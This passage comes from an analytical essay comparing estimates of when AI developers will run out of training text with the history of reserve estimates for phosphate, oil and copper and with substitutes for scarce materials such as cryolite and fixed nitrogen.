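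*Recent revisions of phosphate rock reserves and resources* (Edixhoven, Gupta and Savenije, 2014) traced the IFDC's sources and found that the IFDC's simplified definitions had no clear thresholds for what counts as a reserve. For three of the four major deposits in Morocco and Western Sahara, the IFDC appeared to have counted the whole resource as a reserve. The paper also found that analysts often confused raw ore with concentrate, the upgraded product that mines sell. This confusion makes supplies seem to last longer than they will.

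IFDC responds to worries about scarcity by saying that reserve figures change, because producers plan only a certain number of years ahead. This is true of copper, but it fits Morocco's figure of 50 billion tonnes poorly. Those reserves would last nearly 1,400 years at the present rate of 36 million tonnes a year, much longer than any company plans for.

Jasinski, who still lists the 50 billion, expects no imminent phosphate shortage. Edixhoven and colleagues also see no immediate threat, but they object to using the increase as evidence that reserves will keep growing. An increase is good evidence of that only if both estimates were made to the same standard.

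### OPEC's reserves

Several oil exporters had a political reason to report growth. OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, sets production quotas for its members, and in the 1980s these depended partly on each member's reserves. Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* recounts that five members added 237 billion barrels to their reported reserves between 1984 and 1988: Saudi Arabia 85 billion, the United Arab Emirates 64 billion, Iran 34 billion, Iraq 28 billion and Kuwait 26 billion. Resilience's *Has OPEC misled us about the size of its oil reserves?*, which uses US government data with slightly different dates, shows that each jump happened within a single year and that the Emirates' reserves almost tripled.

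Two details make the timing hard to explain by geology. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia announced no increase for the Neutral Zone, an area they share. Oil & Gas Journal's *Just how much oil does the Middle East really have* suggests that this was because its two owners had no common motive for one. It adds that the countries' reported reserves barely changed in later years, although they went on producing a great deal of oil. Venezuela, another member, more than doubled its figure in 1988 by counting unconventional oil it had previously left out.

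The oil may still exist. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Peak what?*, the consultancy DeGolyer & MacNaughton audited Saudi Arabia and found more recoverable oil than the kingdom had reported in the figures that sceptics doubted. Reserve estimates for old fields do grow, so a government could have had a political reason to announce an increase and still been right about its size. The audit covered only one of the five countries.

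The doubt has limited bearing on Hubbert's world forecast. Even without the 237 billion suspect barrels, the world's past production and proved reserves in 2016 together exceed the total from the fitted logistic curve by more than 900 billion barrels.

### Counting the text on the web

To estimate the stock of text, Villalobos and colleagues needed to know how many pages Google indexes. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages, searched for each one, and noted how many results Google reported. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages, which was their median estimate. The 95% interval runs from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The estimate also depends on the source of the counts, because Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many results as its interface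 for programmers.

Epoch AI estimates that those pages hold about 510 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 2,000 a page. This is the raw stock, and between 10% and 40% of it is estimated to remain after filtering out text that is of no use for training. Developers can also gain something from training on the same text more than once, so the estimate includes a multiplier of up to five for repeated reading. Multiplying the raw stock by the share that remains and by this multiplier gives the effective stock, which Epoch AI estimates at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

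A simple version of the calculation comes close to those numbers:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stock (trillion tokens) | 510 | 510 | 510 |
| Usable share | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Usable text (trillion tokens) | 51 | 102 | 204 |
| Multiplier for repeated reading | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Effective stock (trillion tokens) | 102 | 306 | 1,020 |

The close match at the two ends is partly luck, since this version ignores the twelvefold uncertainty in the number of pages. But it shows that only about a third of the 300 trillion is text. The rest is the estimated value of training on that text again.

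The raw stock resembles all the ore in a mining district, and the usable share resembles the ore rich enough to process. The effective stock is closest to a reserve because it depends on what developers can do with present methods. It isn't quite one, because Epoch AI did not check whether each website allows developers to use its pages.

Dividing mineral reserves by production is misleading because companies prove only what they expect to need. Most of the copper they will eventually mine is therefore missing from the reserve figure. The estimate by Villalobos and colleagues avoids this problem because they tried to count the whole indexed web, including pages that no developer has ever downloaded. It is more like Hubbert's estimate of ultimate recovery than a working inventory, so if it grows, it will be because they misjudged something, not because of routine replenishment.

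### From 2024 to 2028

Epoch AI had already misjudged something in its first forecast, from 2022, but accounts disagree about when that forecast predicted high-quality text would run out. O'Brien (2024), in the Associated Press report *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written*, gives the year as 2026, while Epoch AI itself gives it as 2024.

Both dates have some basis in the paper. According to its abstract, high-quality text will run out, "likely before 2026". In the results, the median date is mid-2024 when projected from past growth in datasets and early 2024 when projected from expected growth in compute, and both 90% intervals end during 2025. Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 2023 to 2027. It seems fairest to call 2024 the central forecast and 2026 a cautious outer limit.

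This forecast was based on an estimated stock of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. By O'Brien's account, Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion. So at least one developer passed the limit at about the time the forecast predicted and found more text to use. The paper was roughly right about how fast datasets would grow and wrong about the stock, as Hubbert had been with his lower estimate of American oil.

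The mistake came from how the researchers defined quality. In 2022 the leading datasets mixed filtered web pages with curated sources such as books, scientific papers and code. The researchers counted the curated text, which came to between 1.5 and 7 trillion words, and assumed that it would make up 30 to 50% of any good dataset, so the supply of curated text limited how much of the web they could count.

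Later experiments removed that limit. According to Epoch AI, some showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold. Others showed that models can train on the same text several times with little loss of benefit, which raised it another two to five times. Together, these increases give a stock of 100 to 250 trillion tokens. The published estimate is slightly higher, at 300 trillion, presumably because the factors are rounded. The central estimate of when the stock will be fully used moved to 2028.

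Most of this growth looks real by the standard that Edixhoven and colleagues apply to phosphate. It came from evidence that poorer text is usable for training, much as steam made heavy oil worth pumping. Nobody had to discover more text, because in 2022 the researchers had already estimated the world's available text at between 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words, a range that easily includes the later figure for the web. The multiplier for repeated reading is harder to judge, because the 2022 estimate counted only text, while the later one also counts the benefit of rereading it. Experiments support the change, but the 10 trillion and 300 trillion figures measure different quantities.

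The 2022 paper also forecast that developers would use up text of any quality between 2030 and 2050. The newer range of 2026 to 2032 is later than the old forecast for good text but earlier than the old forecast for all text, so the date has not simply kept moving later.

The calculation makes another thirtyfold increase unlikely for the indexed web. The usable share can't exceed 100%, and the multiplier stops at five, so 510 trillion raw tokens could yield at most about 2,550 trillion effective ones. That is eight or nine times the present estimate, and reaching it would require training on every page, including spam. The page count may be too low, and better methods might make more than five readings worthwhile, but forecasters now know the size of the web far better than forecasters in 1970 knew how much copper there was. Large growth would probably have to come from text outside the indexed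 web.

### Is private text a reserve?

Ferguson and Levin argue that the "proven reserves" of expensive data are orders of magnitude larger than all the data used so far.

If search engines miss 96% of online data, the lower of the two estimates, there are 24 hidden units of data for every indexed one. At 99.8%, there are about 500. The ratio is much smaller for text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text several large platforms hold, then divided each figure by that platform's share of web traffic to estimate the total for all such sites. Facebook, with about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, implies a total of roughly 3,000 trillion. Reddit, a public site they included as a check, implies only 140 trillion. They settled on the geometric mean, 760 trillion, which they trust only to within a factor of ten.

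Private messages add more. Meta's apps were handling 100 billion a day in 2020, and the researchers estimated an average length of 5.66 words from a sample of WhatsApp messages. They converted this to 4.5 tokens and got 165 trillion tokens a year, or over a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) in total. They seem to have multiplied by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing. Dividing gives about 7 tokens per message, which would make the estimate more than 50% higher, though it is so rough that the difference hardly matters. Email might add another 625 trillion tokens a year, if one in ten messages is original.

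Excluding email, closed platforms and messages together hold roughly three or four times as much text as the indexed web. Ferguson and Levin's percentages are much higher because they cover all data, including video, backups and databases, but Ferguson and Levin are right about orders of magnitude. Villalobos and colleagues think the total, public and private, could reach 3 quadrillion tokens, 200 times what Meta used for Llama 3. In their model, even that much text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

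Social media posts and private messages are an identified resource, because the text exists and its location is known. For the text to count as a reserve, a developer would also have to be able to obtain it and use it profitably today. Villalobos and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that. First, users wrote the text without expecting companies to train on it, so using it would be a grave breach of privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. Second, social media posts are probably of much lower quality than web pages, and nobody has properly measured the quality of private messages. Third, the text is split among rival companies, so no single training run is likely to have all of it.

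Private messages and medical records best fit the USGS category of restricted resources, which are those that laws or regulations bar companies from extracting. A deposit under a national park may be rich and well mapped, but a mining company would mislead its investors by counting it among its reserves.

Other sources on Ferguson and Levin's list belong in different boxes of the table. News archives already licensed to AI companies are reserves, because their owners have agreed a price and delivered the text. Undigitised books and records are an identified resource that might become a reserve if scanning and permission cost less than the text is worth. The 2022 paper gives an estimate of 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words for digitised books, and a guess that these are 2 to 20% of all books published. All published books would then hold between 3 and 90 trillion words. The top of that range, about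 110 trillion tokens, would match all the usable text on the indexed web, while the bottom would add little. The surgeons' hand movements that Ferguson and Levin also mention don't belong in the table, even as an undiscovered deposit, because a deposit must already exist and unrecorded movements leave no data to find.

The oil industry uses the word "reserves" just as loosely. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie announced that AI could help companies unlock an extra trillion barrels, and the head of the American Petroleum Institute told Axios that "the days of predicting peak oil are long gone" (*AI could unleash a trillion more barrels of oil*, 2025). A spokesperson then told Energi Media that "these reserves" were technically accessible but that much of the additional oil was "sub-commercial in current conditions" (*A trillion more barrels of oil*), which means it is not a reserve by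 the USGS definition.

The strongest counterargument is that restrictions can change. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01% of all data, and that the remainder comes to more than 180 zettabytes and doubles every two years. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds tools for using private data, so it has a stake in the answer. Its total is also a poor measure of how much text remains. The 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web would take up about two petabytes, or one part in 90 million of 180 zettabytes, so nearly all of the rest must be something other than text.

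OpenMined is more persuasive about what companies already do. Many businesses now let AI systems consult their internal documents, and OpenAI connects ChatGPT to workplace tools such as Slack and Google Drive. But the model usually just looks up documents as needed, which makes it more useful to that business but adds no text for pretraining. OpenMined also promotes federated methods, which send a model to the data's owner for training and return only the changes to its parameters. If that worked at full scale, with owners' consent, it could make private text usable for pretraining, much as steam injection made heavy oil recoverable. OpenMined doesn't name any leading model that was pretrained this way.

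Users' prompts may be the private text that developers could most easily turn into a reserve. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt were 50 tokens long, which is only a guess, that would be around 45 trillion tokens a year, all held by one company. Much of it would be repetitive, and users might object to its use as strongly as they would to the use of their messages. But OpenAI would not have to negotiate with a rival to get it.

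## Price and technology: how costly supplies become usable

Reserves grow partly because companies learn to work deposits that used to cost too much. In economists' usual explanation, companies extract the easiest material first, so each further barrel or tonne tends to cost more than the last. If buyers still want the material, its price rises, and some poorer deposits become profitable and count as reserves. High prices also encourage companies to fund research. If the research succeeds, the poorer deposits become cheaper to work and the price can fall again.

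Ferguson and Levin apply this sequence to data, but price determines only what is worth extracting with present methods. Research changes the methods, sometimes before prices rise, and this difference matters a good deal for text.

### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out how the price of an exhaustible resource should behave in a competitive market. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* gives a simple example. Suppose oil costs nothing to extract and sells for $100 a barrel, the interest rate is 5%, and owners expect a price of $110 next year. An owner who sells now and banks the money will have only $105 by then, so many owners leave their oil in the ground. That reduces today's supply and raises the price to about $105, where selling now and waiting pay equally well.

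Real oil costs money to extract, so the rule applies to the price minus the extraction cost, a gap that economists call scarcity rent. It must rise at the rate of interest:

(dP/dt)/(P − c) = r

Here P is the price, c is the cost of extracting one more unit, and r is the interest rate. If oil sells for $100 and costs $60 to extract, and the interest rate is 5%, the $40 gap has to grow by 5%, to $42. If the extraction cost stays constant, the price then rises by 2%, to $102.

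Hotelling's rule therefore implies that prices should rise faster than inflation, but they mostly haven't. Schmidt (1988), in *Hotelling's Rule Repealed?*, examined the inflation-adjusted prices of copper, iron, lead, zinc and oil from 1870 to 1986 and found no significant trend. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, reviewed later studies of 11 metals and fuels and found no pattern common to them all. Most of the prices were falling in 1990, when the data ended.

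Technology kept offsetting depletion. Livernois cites an estimate that the cost of finding natural gas would have risen by about 22% a year without new technology, when it actually rose by 2.7%. Unexpected discoveries also lowered prices, because owners have less reason to hold back a resource when they learn there is more of it. In 1987 the USGS estimated at most a 5% chance that the world had 222 billion barrels or more of oil left to discover and develop. By Livernois's count, producers extracted 478 billion barrels over the next two decades and still had more than 1,000 billion in proved reserves. Some sellers, such as OPEC, were also powerful enough to set prices for their own reasons.

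Scarcity rent may also be too small to notice. One study of Canadian nickel put it at no more than 5% of the metal's value. If a rent that small grew by 5% a year, it would add only 0.25% to the price each year, too little to distinguish from ordinary price swings.

The rule did better with old-growth timber in the US Pacific Northwest. Logging companies bid at auction for the right to cut these trees, so their bids measure scarcity rent directly. The bids changed over time roughly as the rule predicts with a plausible interest rate of 8.6%. It probably also helped that no new old-growth forests were being discovered.

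However, flat prices are weaker evidence of abundance than they look. Standard price indices overstate inflation, partly because they are slow to reflect improvements in the quality of goods. Livernois reports that correcting for this turns the long fall in copper's real price between 1870 and 2000 into a significant rise. From 2001 to 2007, the real price of oil rose by 16% a year and that of copper by 26%. The claim that resource prices always come down again therefore depends on the choice of dates and price index.

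### Shale oil before and after the price fell

A price that grows 16% a year reaches almost two and a half times its starting level in six years, and the oil price kept rising until it peaked in 2008. Producers turned to costlier oil during this rise, as we would expect if price response works the way Ferguson and Levin describe.

The costlier oil was in rock too dense for it to flow to an ordinary well. As Kilian (2017) describes in *How the Tight Oil Boom Has Changed Oil and Gasoline Markets*, producers drill down to the layer, turn the drill and continue horizontally through the rock, then pump in water, sand and chemicals under high pressure. The pressure cracks the rock, and grains of sand hold the cracks open so that oil can escape into the well. Geologists had known about this oil for years, and companies had already used horizontal drilling and fracturing separately, but combining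 them made the oil accessible.

Kilian dates the oil boom from November 2008, after the oil price had peaked, and classes it as a technological shock, meaning a change in supply not caused by a change in price. Gas producers had developed similar methods first. The price of American natural gas kept falling after late 2008, so companies moved much of their equipment to oil. On this account, low gas prices helped cause the boom, which people usually credit to high oil prices.

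Higher prices do not always make drilling more productive. Kansas City Fed (2019) researchers measured how much oil and gas new wells produced in their first year for each drilling rig in use. The figure was flat or slightly falling until 2008, even as rising prices brought more drilling. It started to improve afterwards. US production of tight oil nearly quadrupled between November 2011 and March 2015.

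The American benchmark price then fell from $108 a barrel in mid-2014 to $32 in early 2016, according to Kleinberg and Paltsev. At $32, it was below the lowest break-even prices that energy economists had calculated. Companies stopped using about 60% of their rigs, but US output in early 2016 was only 6% below its peak, according to *Unraveling the Oil Conundrum* (Decker, Flaaen and Tito, 2016).

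Part of the explanation is that a company can keep an existing well running as long as its oil sells for more than the operating cost. Decker and colleagues found that this cost fell from about $18 a barrel in 2014 to about $14 in 2015, excluding transport, so most existing wells remained profitable to run. The price needed to justify drilling a new well, usually called the break-even price, is much higher, but it also fell. Companies drilled several wells from one spot without taking the rig apart, doubled the average well's length to about two miles, and pumped in more sand and water. Oilfield service firms cut their charges by about 30%.

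Some of the improvement was temporary. When prices fall, companies drill only their best rock and keep only their best crews, which raises average productivity even if their methods haven't improved. The Kansas City Fed found that first-year output per rig rose from about 400,000 barrels in late 2014 to over a million in early 2017. It then fell to 800,000 by the end of that year, still twice the 2014 level, as prices recovered and companies went back to poorer rock. The lasting gains came mostly from getting more oil per foot drilled. New wells produced about 12 barrels per foot in 2017, compared with four or five in the early 2000s.

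| Year | Average price needed to drill a new well | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 (third quarter) | almost $80 | Kansas City Fed survey |
| 2015 (third quarter) | just over $60 | Kansas City Fed survey |
| 2019 | $50 | Dallas Fed survey |
| 2025 | $65 | Dallas Fed survey |
| 2026 | $66 | Dallas Fed survey |

The first two figures come from data that the Federal Reserve (2016) published with Decker and colleagues' note, and the 2019 figure comes from Plante and Patel's *Breakeven oil prices underscore shale's impact on the market*. The two surveys cover different companies, so the fall from $60 to $50 may partly reflect which companies answered. None of the figures is adjusted for inflation, and inflation probably accounts for much of the rise since 2019.

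Shale also changed how supply responds to price. According to Plante and Patel, even a large price rise around 2010 would have brought out little new oil, but by 2019 a small rise within the range of $50 to $60 a barrel would have brought out a lot.

Even so, producers don't respond to every price rise. In March 2026, with war in Iran disrupting supplies, American crude averaged almost $95 a barrel, far above the $66 that companies in the Dallas Fed (2026) survey said they needed on average. Half of the executives asked had left their drilling plans for the year unchanged, including 69% of those at large firms. Executives expected oil to fall to about $74 by December, and a company that drills a well sells most of its oil at later prices. Reuters' *Oil executives say price swings make it hard to 'drill, baby, drill,'* (2026) reported that volatility was delaying investment. Activity jumped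 in the following quarter, however, according to the next Dallas Fed (2026) survey.

Investors paid for part of the boom. Liberty Street Economics (2022), a New York Fed blog, cites an official estimate that energy companies earned a lower return on equity than manufacturers throughout the fracking years. Morningstar analysts quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *More E&P firms trim 2026 capex plans, says Dallas Fed survey* also think that worsening geology now outweighs the gains from technology in American shale.

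### Copper from poorer ore

Copper shows the same contest over a longer period. The average ore contained 1.7% copper in 1930 and 0.7% in 2010. Even with no metal wasted, a tonne of copper required about 59 tonnes of ore in 1930 and 143 in 2010. Yet *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) reports that producing a tonne of copper took about 70 gigajoules of energy in 1930, 53 in 1970 and 69 in 2010. If energy use per tonne of ore had stayed at its 1930 level, the 2010 figure would have been about 170.

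*Copper Production Technology*, a 1988 chapter from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, dates the copper industry's last great burst of innovation to the first two decades of the twentieth century, when companies began to mine low-grade ore in open pits and concentrate it by flotation. It describes most of what followed as a long series of small improvements. In flotation, workers grind the ore to powder and mix it with water and chemicals so that the copper minerals cling to air bubbles and rise to the surface. This turns ore with less than 1% copper into a concentrate with 20 to 30%, and only the concentrate has to be smelted.

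Volatile markets may have prompted some of this work. *Co-Dependencies in Copper*, a history of the industry from 1900 to 2018, finds that bursts of innovation tended to follow wide swings in price, demand or output. Falling prices can spur innovation as well as rising ones. Schmidt notes that high metal prices in the late 1970s brought expensive mines into production, and that when prices fell, copper companies closed or modernised them and lowered their costs. Shale producers went through a similar process after 2014.

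Better processing kept the copper supply growing and limited energy use, but Philibert and Arndt estimate that copper's real price has roughly doubled since the 1990s. They expect miners to need still higher prices for some of the poorer ore.

### Refining the same web pages

Better cleaning of web pages is the closest equivalent, for text, to better ore processing. Developers first run software that separates a page's main text from menus, advertisements and computer code. They then remove duplicates, which are common on the web. Last, they filter out poor text, often with a classifier, a small model that scores each document. Developers can improve all three steps without collecting new pages. Epoch AI's higher estimate of the stock came partly from better filtering.

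Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much models have gained from improvements in public datasets. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or the reverse, at several sizes of training run.

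Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests with mostly multiple-choice questions. Loss would have been a poor measure because the models had learned from different text. The OLMES scores are noisy, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting points.

In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data were equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and six years of better model recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Together, they would be equivalent to about a 44-fold increase in compute.

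This is a large gain, about 50% a year from data alone. But 10¹⁹ operations is a tiny training run, nearly 58,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset, is far smaller than its 2025 counterpart but still has about 9 billion tokens, so such a run would not have used up even the smallest dataset. The experiment shows that a small model learns more from each token of newer data, but it doesn't show how much longer the supply would last for a large model.

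Patel and Han expect the gain to shrink with scale. A small model can hold little, so its developer has to choose its text carefully, while a large one may learn from poor text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer who needs trillions of tokens would have to train on the remainder dozens of times. They cite evidence that this repetition gives worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality. They also argue that better recipes made very large training runs possible, a benefit their comparison can't capture.

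The 12.0-fold figure also reflects a much larger supply of raw text, not just better refining. OpenWebText contains only pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. UltraFineWeb, the 2025 collection, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model. A filter that favours clear, factual explanation may also suit multiple-choice tests better than it suits the work people now give to AI systems, though nobody has shown how much that matters here.

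Still, refining is the part of the oil and copper story that applies best to text. When metal prices rise, mining companies accept lower-grade ore. AI developers have a similar reason to loosen their filters as their computing power grows faster than the supply of good text. They can work out how strict the filters should be by training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could run this sort of experiment, so progress might speed up. But Patel and Han note that developers "can only curate a fixed set of data by so much".

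### Who sees the price of text?

Refining can improve without a market price, because developers can see from their own training results what better text is worth. Ferguson and Levin's argument also depends on someone outside the AI companies seeing a price and being able to respond to it, because otherwise the price can't bring out new supplies.

A price gap can prompt companies to bring stranded oil to market. From late 2010 until 2015, crude in Cushing, Oklahoma, the hub of American oil trading, sold for less than similar oil from the North Sea. Kilian explains that tight oil was piling up in Cushing because the pipelines ran there from the coast and not the other way. Both prices were public, so companies could see the profit in moving the oil. They reversed one pipeline, built others, and by 2013 were sending more than 40 times as many rail carloads of crude as in 2008. By early 2016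 the two prices were moving together again.

Training text has no public market price. Developers have copied most of their web text without paying, so even if good text becomes scarcer, the people who wrote it earn nothing extra and have no new reason to write more. Licences do have prices, but the two sides usually keep the terms private, and a news archive can't replace a medical library the way one barrel of light crude can replace another. Lawsuits can also make developers pay, but the amount depends on copyright law and how they obtained the text, and the money compensates for past copying without necessarily leading to new writing.

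More fundamentally, Hotelling's reasoning fails for training data because licensing text does not use it up. An oil owner has to choose between selling a barrel now and selling it later, but a publisher can license the same archive to one developer this year and to another next year. A publisher may refuse a low offer in the hope of a better one, but not to save the text for a later sale. The price of a licence therefore mostly reflects bargaining power, legal risk and how useful the text is, and it could stay low even when developers have used nearly all the available text.

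An AI developer whose supply of text has stopped growing gains less and less from extra compute, so it should be willing to pay more and more for additional text. This is a kind of internal price, and it could reach publishers through better offers for their archives. But it would guide what millions of writers produce much less effectively than a world price would.

Paying people to write new text at the scale of pretraining would also be expensive. A trillion tokens is about 800 billion words, and equals about 1% of the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web. At one cent a word, which few professional writers would accept, that much text would cost $8 billion. Ferguson and Levin put OpenAI's spending on licences in the hundreds of millions. Licensing existing text should cost far less per word than commissioning new text, but it limits the supply to what people have already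 written.

### What the money buys

Investors are putting money into data. Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* on the market for training data, reports that a 2026 funding round valued the American company Snorkel AI at more than $3.5 billion, about three times its valuation a year before. Its revenue had grown 18-fold. Mecka AI, a two-year-old company that collects data for humanoid robots, raised $60 million at a valuation of $500 million.

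Snorkel's revenue is a better sign than valuations that customers are spending more, because valuations reflect what investors hope to earn. But its growth is given only as a multiple, and without a starting figure it is hard to tell how much more they are spending. Snorkel used to sell labelling tools to developers and now sells finished datasets. Experts in a field set the rules, software applies them to a small number of real examples to produce many more, and AI-generated material fills some of the gaps. For a model that screens patients for a type of breast cancer, specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and checked them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The finished model was right 93% of the time.

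Mecka pays ordinary people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair machines. This is close to the recording of surgeons' hands that Ferguson and Levin imagined, and it confirms their prediction that companies would pay to capture information nobody used to record. But these recordings aren't text, and robot makers want them for teaching robots to move.

Both businesses fit an industry willing to pay a high price for a small amount of the right data. A few thousand expert records can be worth more to a hospital than a billion ordinary web pages, and such data may improve AI systems in commercially important ways. But 3,200 records, even at 10,000 tokens each, would total 32 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3. Spending on specialist data can grow many times over and add almost nothing to the stock of general text that Villalobos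 and colleagues expect developers to use up.

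## Substitution: what replaced scarce materials and what could replace human text

Buyers who can't get enough of a material, or can't afford it, may meet the same need another way. They can switch to a different material, as households did when they replaced whale oil with kerosene in their lamps. They can manufacture a copy, as chemists did with cryolite, a mineral needed to make aluminium. They can also use less of the material for each unit of output. Ferguson and Levin's argument depends on substitution as well as price, because they expect synthetic data to replace some human text.

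### Whale oil and cryolite

In the 1840s whale oil was the best lamp fuel available in most cities because it burned brightly without smoke. In 1846 the Canadian geologist Abraham Gesner unveiled kerosene, which burned just as well and cost a fraction as much. According to Chemistry World's *A reminder that technological developments aren’t sufficient to solve environmental problems*, kerosene had become the industrial world's preferred lamp fuel by 1870, and whale oil production fell by 80%.

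Kerosene was only one of several competitors to whale oil. Messinger and Trembath point out in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* that the whale catch had been falling for about two decades before kerosene lamps became common. By the 1850s the American market for gas made from coal was a quarter the size of the market for whale and fish oils, and by 1860 the total value of lard oil sales was almost as high as that of sperm whale oil. Buyers could easily compare the light each fuel gave and its price.

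Whalers then found other customers. Chemists learned to harden whale oil into margarine, manufacturers used it as a lubricant, and steamships and harpoon cannons let crews catch species that had been too fast for them. In the 1960s, whalers killed more than 80,000 whales in a year, ten times as many as in the 1840s. Chemistry World credits the 1986 ban on commercial whaling with saving the remaining whales, but Messinger and Trembath, whose essay argues for technological solutions in general, say governments agreed to restrictions only after chemists had developed good replacements for whale-based lubricants. The substitute for whale oil in lamps could not replace it in margarine. Models likewise learn several things from text, such as grammar, facts and reasoning, and a substitute may work well for one and badly for another.

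Cryolite became important after the American Charles Martin Hall and the Frenchman Paul Héroult separately discovered in 1886 that it could be used to make aluminium. Companies make aluminium by passing a current through molten alumina, which melts at about 2,000 °C. Adding cryolite lowers the melting point to about 900 °C (Rabinovich, 2010, *The Stone that Came in from the Cold*). The mineral came from a single mine, at Ivittuut in Greenland, which produced 3.7 million tonnes before it closed in 1987.

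The aluminium industry never found a different material that could replace cryolite. The geologists Pauly and Bailey describe natural cryolite, and now synthetic cryolite, as the only feasible choice. Manufacturers were making the synthetic version before the Greenland mine ran out. The Auckland Star's *Greenland Has Large Deposits of Cryolite* (1941) reported that several countries were already making it, and that American aluminium companies expected it to serve very well if Greenland's supply stopped. Geologists declared the deposit exhausted only in 1962, and work in the mine's last decades was mostly reprocessing ore that earlier miners had thrown away. Cryolite was a good candidate for copying because it is a simple compound of sodium, aluminium and fluorine, which are all available elsewhere, and because a chemist can check that the copy matches the original.

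### Crookes, wheat and nitrogen

In 1898, the British chemist William Crookes warned in his *Address of the President before the British Association*, given in Bristol, that the world would run short of wheat. He counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters", mostly people of European descent, who needed 2,324 million bushels a year. The latest harvest had produced 1,921 million. He thought farmers could plant at most another 100 million acres with wheat, which would feed the growing number of bread-eaters only until 1931.

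After that, farmers would have to grow more on each acre. The world average was 12.7 bushels, and Crookes calculated that 20 would meet the demand he expected in thirty years without any new land. He knew fertiliser could do this because a field at Rothamsted, an English research station, had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over 13 years without manure and 36.4 over the next 13 with sodium nitrate and other minerals. That came to about 23 pounds of nitrate for each extra bushel. At that rate, raising the world average to 20 bushels would take about 12 million tons a year.

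Nearly all the nitrate came from desert beds in Chile, which exported about 1.2 million tons a year. On a generous estimate, the beds would last fifty years at a million tons a year, but only four years at the rate Crookes thought necessary.

Crookes also proposed making nitrate from air. Air is 78% nitrogen, but wheat can't use the gas until it has been "fixed", or combined with another element such as hydrogen or oxygen. Crookes had shown in 1892 that a strong electric current makes air burn, producing nitrogen compounds that chemists can turn into nitrate. From a colleague's measurements, he calculated that making a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours. With hydroelectricity from Niagara, it would cost no more than £5, compared with £7.50 for a ton from Chile.

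Crookes was too optimistic about the electricity. He said that Niagara alone could power the production of 12 million tons a year, but by his own figures that would take about 19 gigawatts running day and night, several times what the whole river could generate. A Norwegian company did begin fixing nitrogen with electric arcs in 1905, which it could afford because Norway had very cheap hydroelectric power.

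A different reaction won. On 13 October 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent for making ammonia directly from nitrogen and hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The gases react only under high pressure, at high temperature, and with a catalyst to speed the reaction. Smith, Hill and Torrente-Murciano (2020), in *Current and future role of Haber–Bosch ammonia in a carbon-free energy landscape*, give the conditions in today's plants as 150 to 250 times atmospheric pressure and 400 to 450 °C, with an iron catalyst. Only about 15% of the gas turns into ammonia on each pass, so the plant removes the ammonia and recycles the rest. Carl Bosch led the team at the chemical company BASF that built equipment strong enough for these pressures and temperatures, and BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant* dates the first factory to 1913. The patent came ten years after Crookes's speech, and industrial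 production began five years after the patent.

The new process needed far less energy. Crookes's figure works out at about 300 megajoules per kilogram of fixed nitrogen. Ammonia plants in the mid-1950s used more than 60 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia, or over 73 megajoules per kilogram of nitrogen, and the best plants now use about half that. This later improvement is an example of using less of a resource per unit of output. Such savings have a limit, because a tonne of ammonia stores 18.6 gigajoules of chemical energy and no plant can make it with less.

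The shortage Crookes predicted had not arrived by 1931. The world had a glut of wheat that year, partly because farmers had ploughed up so much new land. But he was right that much would come to depend on fixed nitrogen. Erisman (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimates that fertiliser from the Haber–Bosch process was feeding 48% of the world's people by 2008. Farmers were using about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, roughly fifty times the nitrogen in Crookes's 12 million tons of nitrate.

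The hydrogen used to make synthetic fertiliser comes from natural gas, oil and coal, so the world replaced its dependence on Chilean nitrate with more dependence on fossil fuels. Cheap fertiliser also made farmers less careful with it. Erisman reports that the share of applied nitrogen that ended up in cereal crops fell from about 80% in 1960 to about 30% in 2000.

### Phosphorus, and what a substitute needs

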